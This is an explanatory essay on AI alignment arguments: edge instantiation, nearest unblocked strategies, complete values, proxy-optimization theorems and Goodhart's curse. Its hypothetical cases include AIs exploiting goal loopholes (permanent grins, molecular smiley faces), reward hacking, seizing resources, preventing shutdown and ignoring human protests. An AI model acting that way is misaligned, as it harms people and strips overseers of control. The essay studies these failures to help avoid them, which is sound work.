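# Edge instantiation, nearest unblocked strategies, and whether a world-optimizing AI needs complete values

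## What do the two arguments claim, and what are complete values?

Edge instantiation and the nearest unblocked strategy are two patterns that some researchers expect from an AI that searches hard for the best way to reach a goal. Edge instantiation is the tendency of the highest-scoring option to be an extreme case that people would not recognise as what they meant. If people forbid that option, the AI tends to choose the most similar option that the prohibition fails to cover, which is called the nearest unblocked strategy. Both ideas belong to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and come largely from the American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. They are used mainly in an argument about how much of human values a powerful AI needs to have.

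The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a case that shows both patterns in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and John Danaher retells it for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Programmers give a very capable AI the goal of making people smile, expecting it to tell jokes. The AI finds it more efficient to paralyse everyone's facial muscles in a permanent grin. Suppose the programmers foresee this and change the goal to "make us smile without directly interfering with our facial muscles". The AI then stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles, which produces the same permanent grin without violating the new wording.

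### The terms

An AI's goal is whatever it ranks its options by. The true values are what the people concerned care about, or would care about on reflection, and they are the standard for judging the outcome. A proxy is a goal that only approximates the true values, such as "make people smile" in place of "make people happy". A maximizer is an agent that picks whichever available option scores highest on its goal. A patch, such as the clause about facial muscles, is a penalty or prohibition added to the goal to exclude one kind of bad option.

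Sensible people can choose a bad proxy without any slip in their reasoning. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, a page on a website of explanatory articles, sets out how. Call the proxy U and the true values V. The programmers think over some options, find that π₁ (telling jokes) has the highest expected U among them, and see that π₁ is also good by V. They conclude that a U-maximizer will do good. But the AI searches a larger set of options, which contains π₁ and also a π₀ that never crossed their minds, with

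E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁],

where E[U | π] is the score to expect if the AI follows π. The maximizer takes π₀, however badly π₀ does by V.

A real proposal met this kind of objection at the 2009 Singularity Summit. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI should maximize its gain in compressing the data from its senses, and he expected science and art to result. Yudkowsky replied in the question period that the AI would score far higher by building a device that encrypts very regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. Once the AI has the key, data that had looked like noise compresses to almost nothing, and the AI can repeat the process forever.

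So far π₀ could be any oversight. Edge instantiation is the further claim that π₀ will tend to lie at an extreme. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* illustrates this with an AI whose goal is to produce as many smiling faces as possible. The goal's loose wording lets many things count as a smile, including ordinary ones. The AI picks an extreme one because smaller smiles leave room for more of them, so it scores highest by turning all the matter within reach into molecular smiley faces. The goal doesn't mention size, so the search makes the faces as small as needed to maximize the count.

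How much this matters depends on the AI's job. A world-optimizer, which Bostrom calls a "sovereign", decides on its own how the world should go, with no limit on scope or effort. A task-limited AI, which he calls a "genie", carries out jobs it can finish with limited effort, in a limited place and time. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* adds the condition that more effort must not keep raising the AI's score, or the job never ends. Curing cancer could be such a task. Describing a cure that kills no patients and has no bad side effects is hard, but it might be simpler than describing everything people value. A task-limited AI can still be extremely intelligent, because the limit applies to what people ask of it.

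### Missing values and misweighted values

A goal has complete values, or full coverage, if it includes everything people care about. According to Arbital, an AI with full coverage that was told to make people safe would not reduce their freedom to zero, because freedom would also count in its ranking. A complete goal can still weigh things wrongly, since completeness only requires that they be included.

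Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) is mostly about what happens when part of human values is missing. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing over and over, so it spends the rest of time replaying one optimized experience. Another mind seeks the feelings people enjoy but lacks the idea that those feelings should be about something real, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends while doing neither. He also describes an agent that makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he says he doesn't know whether such an agent is possible.

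*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Its values are inaccurate, but hardly anyone would have reason to fear it.

Omitting something from a maximizer's goal differs from underweighting it because the maximizer will give up all of what its goal omits for any gain elsewhere, however small. If the goal includes something but gives it too little weight, losing it still lowers the score, so the AI gives up too much of it but usually has a reason to stop. This difference shrinks as the weight approaches zero. A complete goal can still have either of two defects that Thorstad names. In "catastrophic underweighting", an AI counts some kinds of human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. In "rapid swamping", feasible gains on some other goal outweigh the badness of disempowerment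 altogether.

Yudkowsky tends to conflate omitting a value with giving it the wrong weight. In a 2013 passage that Danaher quotes for the IEET, he compares a goal system that is 90% right to a phone number with nine of ten digits correct. He then returns to the boredom example, this time imagining a species that has a much weaker sense of boredom and might end in the same endless replay. A low weight may do as much damage as an omission, but examples in which a value is missing cannot establish this, so the claim needs its own argument.

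An AI can understand complete values without having them. Katja Grace's reading-group summary *Superintelligence 12* (2014) reports Bostrom's point that a clever AI given the goal of making people smile will know what we meant, but its goal will still be to make people smile. The values don't have to be written down to be complete. A goal can refer to them, as in "do what I should wish for", or the AI can learn them from people. Bostrom thought that coding a complete set of human goals by hand was hopeless and looked to learning instead.

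### Two premises about goals and values

Both arguments need the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (Bostrom 2012, *The Superintelligent Will*). By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, not wisdom about which ends are worth having. He allows small exceptions, since a very unintelligent system might not have the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* has a strong form, in which pursuing a goal adds no difficulty beyond working out how to reach it. For example, if aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make many.

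Bostrom's thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones builders are likely to produce. Recent critics focus on the second question. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees that human values are too complex to program but argues that language models absorb them from human text, so the thesis does not apply to such models. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligence would need its goals in the form of crude instructions. He told GPT-4o, by then far from the best model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and cited the harm. These objections don't refute Bostrom's thesis, because a machine that learned decent goals from text is only one of many possible machines. They do count against the assumption that today's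 methods would leave a powerful AI with a goal as bare as "maximize smiles". However, one refusal is weak evidence about what a strong optimizer would do, because a model can give the right answer by understanding human values without sharing them.

Petersen (2016) objects on different grounds in *Superintelligence as superethical*. He argues that if a superintelligence has to learn its final goals, it must reason about whether they fit with one another and with its beliefs, and that ethical considerations can enter through this reasoning. He grants that coherence alone may not be enough to make it ethical, since a perfectly coherent Caligula seems possible, and he relies on further beliefs that he expects any superintelligence to hold.

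The other premise is complexity of value, the claim that human values have no short description. If they had one, orthogonality would be a much smaller worry, because builders could write the true values into the AI in full, and the most extreme solution would be the best one. Arbital's *Complexity of value* starts from a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that people value for their own sake, among them life, pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, freedom and novelty. The list can't be shortened by treating freedom as only a means to happiness. People with more freedom are often happier, so an AI with only a little power to promote happiness might give them more freedom. An AI with a great deal of power would have more effective ways to produce happiness that involve no freedom, such as creating large numbers of brains fixed at maximum pleasure.

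Arbital divides the premise into three claims: values consist of many independent facts, no clever principle generates those facts, and small changes to the full description destroy most of the value. It supports the second claim by counting how few strings have short descriptions. Fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed even to 990 bytes. This is a fair starting point for a random string, but human values came from evolution and culture, and the page offers no general proof. It even allows that a short program might find human values by rerunning entire evolutionary histories. Nobody could acceptably run such a program, so the premise amounts to the claim that no short and usable description exists. The example for the third claim is another omission. An AI has 950 of the 1,000 bytes but achieves none of the value, rather than 95% of it, because the missing bytes said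 that someone must be conscious to experience the good life.

In a comment on the same page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that the arguments depend much on the complexity of human values. Even if every human were certain of wanting only as much diamond as possible, he writes, nobody would be ready to commit irrevocably to one concrete specification of that wish. If he is right, the arguments require only that people be unable to state a goal to which they would irrevocably commit.

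### From genies to Arbital

The worry is much older than computers and appears in stories of genies and King Midas. Grace traces its application to AI back to the 1947 story *With Folded Hands*. Yudkowsky gave it its modern form in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), which contains no AI but imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, and the owner asks for her to be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the owner rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The story illustrates both edge instantiation and nearest unblocked strategies, though it doesn't use those names, and Yudkowsky draws the strong conclusion that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

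In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that the essay is about how much information human values contain, which matters for what one would have to get a superintelligence to want. He rejected readers' later interpretation of the essay as a prediction that AI systems would fail to understand human values.

In 2009, *Value is Fragile* claimed that a future without detailed inheritance from human values would contain almost nothing of worth. Bostrom's 2014 book supplied the term "perverse instantiation" for an AI that fulfils its goal in a way that defeats its programmers' intentions. Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Christiano and others wrote the Arbital pages between about 2015 and 2017, according to *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, LessWrong's announcement that it had imported them. The pages separated ideas that the older stories had mixed. They classed edge instantiation as a special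 case of the unforeseen maximum, and *Nearest unblocked strategy* gave the failure of patches its own name and described when it occurs.

### The choice and the full argument

Yudkowsky concludes on the edge instantiation page that the builders of a powerful AI must do at least one of the following: give it full coverage of values, limit its optimization so that no part of its search drives towards extremes, make it low impact, or find another way to avoid the problem. With limited optimization, ambiguous instructions would still be a severe problem, but the AI would no longer seek out their worst readings. A low-impact AI does its job while changing as little else as possible, whether or not people value the things it leaves alone. Yudkowsky treats limited optimization and low impact as open problems, and reports no formula for low impact that plausibly captures the intended meaning.

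Together with the distinction between world-optimizers and task-limited AIs, this gives the whole argument:

1. Intelligence does not by itself bring good goals, so a very capable AI could have almost any goal.
2. Human values have no short, usable description, so the goal that people give an AI will probably be a proxy that leaves something out.
3. A maximizer that searches a large range of options will tend to choose an extreme one, in which it sacrifices whatever the proxy leaves out.
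4. For some human values, leaving out just one destroys most or all of the worth of the outcome.
5. Patches do not cure this, because the search moves to the nearest option that the patch fails to cover.
6. A powerful AI therefore needs complete values, limited optimization, low impact or some other escape.
7. A world-optimizer has unlimited scope and effort, so it cannot rely on restraint and must have complete values.
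8. A task-limited AI can rely on restraint, so it can do without most human values.

Steps 3 and 5 assume that the AI is a maximizer, or at least contains a search that behaves like one. Christiano accepts that an AI built to maximize an explicit goal minus a list of exceptions "looks totally doomed", and infers that reasonable people will build something else. Yudkowsky replies in the same Arbital comments that the alternatives will also contain a maximizing search somewhere, once their designers spell them out. Step 7 assumes that an AI cannot both decide how the whole world goes and limit how hard it searches or how much it changes. Step 8 assumes that a limited task leads to a limited search, although an AI could pursue a very small task with enormous effort.

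## Why does a strong optimizer push what its goal leaves out to extremes?

The most common explanation of edge instantiation is a remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), he wrote that a system optimizing a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result terrible. Russell compares this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

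In the smiling-faces example, the unconstrained variable is the size of each smile. If the AI has a quantity M of matter and puts m into each smile, it can make M/m smiles, so halving m doubles the score.

Arbital adds an example based on the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Someone asks an AI to fill a cauldron, which takes about four buckets of water. But the AI's score rises with all the water that touches the inside of the cauldron, directly or through other water. Four thousand buckets therefore score higher than four, and the AI floods the workplace. Its goal mentions water but not a dry floor, so the AI pushes the amount of water to an extreme even though this soaks the floor.

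### Selection and ambiguity

The wording in both examples makes odd results possible, since "smile" and "fill" cover many things that nobody had in mind, but maximization pushes the results to extremes. A maximizer tends to choose the smallest smiles because they score highest. An AI that chose at random among all the things that count as smiles might surprise us, but it would have no systematic tendency to choose the smallest.

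How much this matters depends on how hard the AI searches. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, describe the strength of a search by a number k, its optimizing power. In one of their examples, the probability that the AI ends up with option x is proportional to

p(x) · e^(k·g(x)),

where p(x) is the probability of x without any optimization and g(x) is its score. Imagine a million ordinary options that each score 1 and a single extreme option that scores 2, all equally likely at the start. With k = 0, the AI has about a one-in-a-million chance of ending up with the extreme option. The chance is about 2% at k = 10, 55% at k = 14 and 99.8% at k = 20. The goal is equally ambiguous throughout, and only the search has changed.

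The difference matters for a reply by Bill Hibbard, who had suggested giving AIs the goal of making people smile. *Magical Categories* quotes his objection that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, so tiny pictures of smiley faces would not fool it. This is a good answer to the ambiguity, because an AI that counted only real human smiles would have no reason to make molecular ones. But it would still look for the way to get the most real smiles, and the goal would still leave out whether the people smiling were happy or free. The AI could therefore still choose Bostrom's permanent grins, which are on real human faces.

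### A budget split over four goods

A small calculation shows how an omission does its damage. Suppose that an AI divides a budget of 100 between four goods, and that the true value V of the result is the sum of their natural logarithms:

V = ln x₁ + ln x₂ + ln x₃ + ln x₄, with x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 100.

The logarithm is a simple way to represent diminishing returns. When people have an amount x of a good, a little more is worth about 1/x per unit, so it is always best to increase the scarcest good. The best division is therefore 25 each, which gives V = 4 ln 25, or about 12.9.

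If the AI's goal leaves out the fourth good, its proxy is U = ln x₁ + ln x₂ + ln x₃. However scarce the fourth good becomes, moving a bit more of the budget away from it raises U. The AI therefore moves as much as it can to the other three goods, which get about 33.3 each. The true value is then 10.5 − 4.6, or about 5.9, if the fourth good can't fall below 0.01, and about −3.3 if it can fall to one millionth.

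The table follows the AI from a starting point at which the fourth good has far more than its best share.

| Omitted good | Each of the other three | Proxy score U | True value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 6.91 | 11.16 |
| 25 | 25 | 9.66 | 12.88 |
| 10 | 30 | 10.20 | 12.51 |
| 1 | 33 | 10.49 | 10.49 |
| 0.01 | 33.33 | 10.52 | 5.91 |
| 0.000001 | 33.33 | 10.52 | −3.30 |

At first, both scores rise as the omitted good falls from 70 to 25, so anyone who tested the AI at this stage would conclude that its goal was fine. Arbital warns of the same problem with an AI that aims to produce smiles. A weak AI may only be able to produce smiles by making people happy, so it appears to work as intended until it gains other options.

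Most of the harm comes at the very end of the optimization, when the proxy score barely improves. As the omitted good falls from 1 to one millionth, the proxy score rises by only 0.03, while the true value drops by 13.8. A weaker optimizer might stop before reaching that last 0.03, but a maximizer continues because its goal favors any increase in the score, however small.

### The general model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, the state of the world, s, is a list of L attributes that a person cares about. The person's true utility is continuous and rises with every attribute. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents scarcity. C also rises with every attribute, so increasing one eventually requires decreasing another. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

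The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes. The robot then changes the world gradually, always within the constraint, and its proxy score approaches the highest possible value, or grows without limit if there is no highest value. The model makes no other assumption about the route the robot takes.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. To prove this, suppose that some omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly, which would free up some resources without changing the proxy score. It could then use those resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy score, so the supposed final state was not the best one.

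This result gives exact conditions for what Russell said happens "often". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that a state with every omitted attribute at its minimum may still be optimal, so the result doesn't yet show that anything bad happens.

Their second theorem gives the conditions under which optimizing an incomplete proxy can make the outcome arbitrarily bad. For any level of true utility u and any incomplete proxy, optimization eventually brings true utility down to u or lower, as long as the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds if and only if, for every u, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and have a utility of at least u is compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u.

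Compactness leads to this result because it guarantees that, among the possible states with true utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can lower an omitted attribute a little further, if the floor allows it, and raise a named one. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state in the group, so its true utility must be below u. A robot that keeps raising its proxy score eventually exceeds that highest score too, and its true utility is then also below u.

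The most natural reason for compactness to hold is diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the gain in true utility per unit of scarce resources spent on it. Given some further technical conditions, compactness holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. The four goods have a sensitivity of 1/x, and they satisfy compactness if we treat the logarithm of each share as the attribute. This logarithm falls without limit as the share approaches zero, so the true value in the table has no lower bound.

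The paper's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. Ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, true utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same happens with every other pair of attributes the designers could have chosen.

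The best possible outcome is 5 for each attribute, a total of 20. Suppose the platform starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. The system can pass through the best outcome, but it ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and zero for diversity and well-being, a total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the example as a case of their second theorem, but its losses can't grow without limit. Because the constraint uses squares, pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, so the system stops at zero.

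The first theorem also covers some proxies that measure nothing of value. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) notes that the proof assumes the proxy increases with the attributes it includes, but does not assume that true utility does. The number of smiles is such a proxy, because people value smiles mostly as a sign of happiness. If smiles and happiness compete for resources, an optimizer that maximizes smiles reduces happiness to its minimum, no matter how strongly the two were correlated before.

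Economists knew much of this before AI researchers did. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) traces the idea to Holmström and Milgrom, who proved in 1991 that people with several tasks shift their effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. The paper argues that the problem gets worse as AI agents gain more tools. The number of ways an agent's work can be good or bad grows with the number of combinations of tools, but evaluators add checks at most in proportion to the number of tools, so the share of quality that anyone checks falls towards zero. This is a theorem, but it depends on the combinatorial growth, which the paper assumes as an axiom.

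These results all concern a fixed goal that leaves something out. Cross and colleagues show that a goal that includes every attribute but weighs them wrongly can also fail. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee of harm doesn't hold if people can change the proxy along the way or if the robot holds the omitted attributes fixed.

### When the effect fails

The proof of the first theorem relies on the claim that lowering an omitted attribute frees resources for a named one. This can be false when the omitted attribute helps produce the named one. An AI that runs a factory and cares only about output will let the workers sleep, since exhausted workers produce less. It will allow as much sleep as is best for output, which may be close to what the workers would choose, but it won't give them free time that doesn't help production. If the AI finds a better means of production, such as replacing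 the workers with machines, their sleep will no longer affect its score.

The step also fails if the omitted thing doesn't compete with the named ones. An AI filling a cauldron has no reason to change the colour of the walls, and most of the world is just as irrelevant to a small job. Less of it is irrelevant to a goal that can always use more resources, because almost everything people value consists of matter and needs energy and space. *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* (AI Impacts, 2017) reproduces a passage in which Russell also expects any sufficiently capable system to seek physical and computational resources to succeed at its task. If he is right, few of the things an open-ended goal omits will be irrelevant to a powerful AI pursuing it.

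In other cases the AI pushes the omitted thing to its minimum, but the result is tolerable. Suppose the true value of the four goods were the sum of their square roots instead of their logarithms. Equal shares would give 20. If the AI's goal left out one good and that good's share fell to zero, the total would still be 17.3, a loss of only 13%. The AI behaves exactly as before, and the loss is smaller only because people mind less having none of something.

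Neth uses this point to criticize the second theorem. Take a world with two features, happiness x and beauty y, whose true utility is x + y. The constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and each feature has a floor of zero. An AI that maximizes happiness alone ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 of each, true utility falls from 6 to 4.25, but if it started with 2 of each, true utility rises from 4 to 4.25 and people are better off for having used the proxy. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether optimization helps or harms. The theorem shows that optimization would be harmful if the floors were low enough, which they might not be.

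Neth also thinks compactness is too strong a condition, because it can hold only if there is no limit to how bad things can get. Surely a proxy can fail even when there is such a limit. When compactness doesn't hold, a proxy may fail or may be harmless. Suppose two goods share a budget of 5 and each unit of the second is always worth twice as much as a unit of the first. A proxy that includes only the second good then leads to the best possible outcome, because the best allocation spends nothing on the first.

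Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best possible state has at least one omitted feature above its floor. In that case, the first theorem implies that optimizing the proxy can't lead to a best state, although it may still improve on the present. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its floor today and every possible world with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. Under this condition, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded.

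These conditions fit the argument better than compactness does, but they also show how much the argument depends on a judgement about values. Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it requires that there be something whose loss no gain elsewhere could make up for. No theorem about optimization can establish that. It is easy to believe of consciousness or freedom, but much harder to believe of every item on a long list of human values, so omitting an arbitrary value need not be a disaster.

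All of these theorems also concern the long run. As Neth says, they don't establish how soon true utility starts to fall, which depends on the optimizer and the route it takes.

### Modest targets and an uncertain world

In the examples so far, the AI's goal has been to get as much of something as possible. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers an AI whose goal is an ordinary amount. Suppose an AI could make 10 widgets by working conventionally, 15 by working efficiently, or 10^60 by taking over the world. It has a reason to take over if its goal is to make as many as possible, but seems to have none if its goal is to make exactly 15.

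But chance events affect production, and this changes the answer. If the AI's score is −(w − 15)², where w is the number of widgets, then its expected score is

−Var(w) − (E(w) − 15)².

The AI can bring the second term to zero by doing its job, but it can improve the first only by reducing the random variation in output. Even with a normal target of 15, output that never varies would be unusual, and the AI gets closer to it by building spare capacity, controlling its suppliers and removing people who might interfere. The possible gain is small once production is fairly steady, but as in the table, a small gain is enough for a maximizer whose goal includes nothing that weighs against it. A modest target therefore removes the most obvious reason for extreme behaviour, but not every reason.

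Uncertainty might also make an AI more careful. *AGI is likely to be cautious*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that Russell's remark holds only when the optimizer knows its environment perfectly. In textbook problems, the optimizer can set the variables to any values and then try others, but in the real world some changes are permanent, as when a planet falls into a black hole. A very intelligent AI would know that it might be wrong about physics, or that unknown rivals might notice its plans, so it would avoid irreversible steps and spend a long time learning before committing itself.

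This is a reasonable point about timing, but it offers people little protection. Readers of the essay replied that learning takes resources. An AI might want a decent part of the Earth's resources for a better telescope, and it would want to make sure nobody could shut it down in the meantime. It could take control without killing anyone and decide later whether killing people would be a mistake. The essay itself says that an AI might store human DNA and then regard our elimination as reversible. A cautious AI keeps things because they might prove useful for its goal, so people are in the same position as the factory workers, who get sleep only as long as output depends on it.

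## How much error in its values can a strong optimizer tolerate?

An AI whose goal includes everything people care about may still give some of it the wrong weight. In the example of the four goods, this does surprisingly little harm. Suppose the AI's goal includes the fourth good, but at half its proper weight:

U = ln x₁ + ln x₂ + ln x₃ + ½ ln x₄.

The AI then divides its budget of 100 in proportion to the weights. The first three goods get about 28.6 each, and the fourth gets 14.3 instead of 25. The true value falls from 12.88 to 12.72, a loss of 0.16. If the fourth good has a tenth of its proper weight, the loss is 1.3, and at a hundredth it is 3.5. The losses are modest because of diminishing returns. As the fourth good gets scarcer, each further cut lowers the AI's score by more, so even a small weight eventually makes the AI stop cutting.

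Now take diminishing returns out of the AI's goal and make one weight 1% too high:

U = 1.01x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄.

Each additional unit of the first good adds 1.01 to the score, no matter how much of it there already is, while a unit of any other good adds 1. The AI therefore spends its whole budget on the first good. If people still value the goods logarithmically, and no good can fall below 0.01, the true value drops to −9.2.

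The same behaviour would be almost harmless if people's values had no diminishing returns either. Suppose people valued the fourth good 1% more than the others and the AI mistakenly favoured the first. The best possible outcome would be worth 101 to them, and they would get one worth 100. The damage in the earlier case occurs because the AI treats the goods as interchangeable and people do not. Neth mentions such proxies, which respond to every feature people value but combine the features in a simpler way.

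A maximizer can tolerate any error in its values that is small for every option. If its utility function U never differs from the true value V by more than e on any available option, the option it chooses is at most 2e worse than the best one, because U can be at most e too high for the AI's choice and at most e too low for the best option. The dangerous kind of error is tiny for nearly all options and large for a few, since a strong search may find one of those few.

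### Errors that a test can miss

Cross and colleagues ask how bad the outcome can be when an AI has passed a test of its values. In one of their examples, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People assign a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to turning one train, depending on which, and 0 to turning both, because the trains would crash. The AI agrees with people about three of the four outcomes but assigns the crash a value of 1, so it chooses the crash.

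Being wrong about one outcome is always enough to make such a disaster possible, unless people regard some outcomes as perfect. Then the disaster is possible only if the AI is wrong about all the perfect outcomes and at least one other. A junction with 20 switches has more than a million settings, so even a test that tolerates only one error in a million could accept a disastrous goal.

If the possible states of the world form a continuum, no test of this type is strict enough. An AI's goal could match people's true values except for a very narrow spike at the worst possible state, which the AI would then rank highest. However low an error rate the test allows, a goal with a narrow enough spike will pass. These theorems show that such goals exist, but not that training would produce them. Cross and colleagues concede that the spiked goal is not particularly natural, and they expect the most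 natural goals that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

Cross and colleagues' third model concerns goals that include everything that matters but weight it wrongly. An AI runs a restaurant and cares about how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. With a fixed budget, it can make many cheap meals or fewer good ones. They prove that every achievable combination in which one quantity can rise only if the other falls is optimal for some goal that increases with both. Under one such goal, the AI serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

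Completeness alone therefore guarantees little. But the theorem requires only that the AI's goal increase with every attribute, however slightly. An attribute could have a weight of one in a million, which is almost the same as leaving it out, so the theorem does not show that modest errors in the weights are dangerous.

### Goodhart's curse

A strong optimizer also tends to find errors in its goal, even when they are random and favour no option in advance. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* begins its explanation with auctions. Suppose an item is worth $10 to every bidder, and each bids $10 plus a random error. Each bidder is as likely to bid too much as too little, but the winner is probably someone who bid too much. Economists call this the winner's curse.

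The optimizer's curse extends the idea to any choice between uncertain options. Someone who estimates the value of each option and picks the highest will tend to have overestimated the one they pick. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler with introducing the curse in 2006. The curse is easy to overlook. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined a sample of 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* and found that 53 used an evaluation method that the curse makes too optimistic. Even combining accurate models, randomized data and separate test samples did not fix the problem.

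The curse is worst when some estimates are much noisier than others. Arbital gives an example with ten actions. Five have a true value of 10, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The other five have a true value of −20, and their errors have a standard deviation of 100. The highest estimate among the good actions will usually be about 12. Each bad action has a 63% chance of an estimate below that, so the chance that all five fall below it is 0.63⁵, or about 10%. Someone who chooses the action with the highest estimate will therefore choose a bad one about nine times in ten. The winning estimate averages about 99, but the true value of the chosen action averages −17, which is worse than the average of −5 from choosing at random.

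Smith and Winkler's remedy is to trust noisy estimates less. Suppose the chooser knows how noisy each estimate is, and knows that actions like these have an average value of −5 with a standard deviation of 15. By the usual Bayesian formula, a noisy estimate of 100 then shrinks to about −3, while a precise estimate of 12 hardly changes, and the chooser almost always takes a good action. Arbital's objection is that this works only if the chooser is right about the noise. A search over a very large range of options will tend to find those whose noise the chooser has underestimated.

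Yudkowsky combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, which is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which made the number of lines a worse guide to their productivity. The result, Goodhart's curse, is that strongly optimizing a proxy tends to select options the proxy overrates. This can happen even though the AI looks only for high scores, because flaws in its goal are one source of them. A more powerful AI searches more options, so it has more chances to find a flaw.

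According to Arbital, an AI that treats its goal as an estimate and improves it as it learns would correct some errors, but it needs a definition of what it is estimating, and that definition can also be wrong. Suppose the builders define human values by the wrong fact about human brains. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it treats human protests as evidence and avoids doing anything people object to, which protects them from the error. Later it scans a brain and works out that, by its definition, people most want heroin. It then ignores their protests because it has nothing more to learn from them.

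### When the highest score is still the best choice

An overrated option can still be the best choice, as in an example that Arbital credits to the mathematician Scott Garrabrant. Suppose that an option's score is the sum of its true value and an independent error, and that the true value and the error each have a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An option that scores 6 then has an expected true value of 3, while an option that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. The maximizer gets half of the score on average, but it still does best by choosing the option with the highest score.

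*The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* shows how a small change reverses this. U and V are still positively correlated, but only points inside a large circle are possible, so U² + V² cannot exceed some limit. As the maximizer searches more points, it first finds options with higher U and higher V. Eventually it finds points close to the one with the highest possible U, where V is zero. The correlation holds among ordinary options, but the limit on what is possible determines the result at the extreme.

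*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization can break the link between a proxy and a goal.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for error | The winner of an auction has probably bid too much |
| Extremal | A link that holds in ordinary cases fails in extreme ones | A rule relating wind speed to height, learned near the ground, fails high in the atmosphere |
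| Causal | Acting on the proxy changes its relation to the goal | A teacher alters students' grades, which adds nothing to their learning |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the proxy | People breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones |

Any inexact proxy has the regressional problem, but in Garrabrant's normal example it only makes the gains smaller than the proxy score indicates. Edge instantiation is closer to the extremal variant. Smiles track happiness fairly well in ordinary life, but that relationship is untested for molecular smiley faces. Arbital notes an asymmetry in this case that may hint at the general condition for Goodhart's curse. Making people truly happy would produce more smiles than usual, though only a tiny fraction of the possible number, while producing the most smiles possible would create no happiness.

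### How rare are large errors?

Even purely regressional errors can make optimization useless if very large errors are common enough. This depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. In a normal distribution, they become rare very fast. Among values at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% reach 5. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, extreme values become rare much more slowly.

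Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, study selection by a score U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an error independent of V. If V and X are both normally distributed, a very high score most likely comes from a fairly high V and a fairly high X, because an extreme value of either is so rare. If both are heavy-tailed, it most likely comes from an enormous value of one and an ordinary value of the other. When the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the enormous value is almost always the error. In that case, the expected true value of the chosen option rises at first as the search gets stronger, but eventually falls back to that of a random option. If the error's tail is lighter than an exponential distribution's, the expected true value keeps rising.

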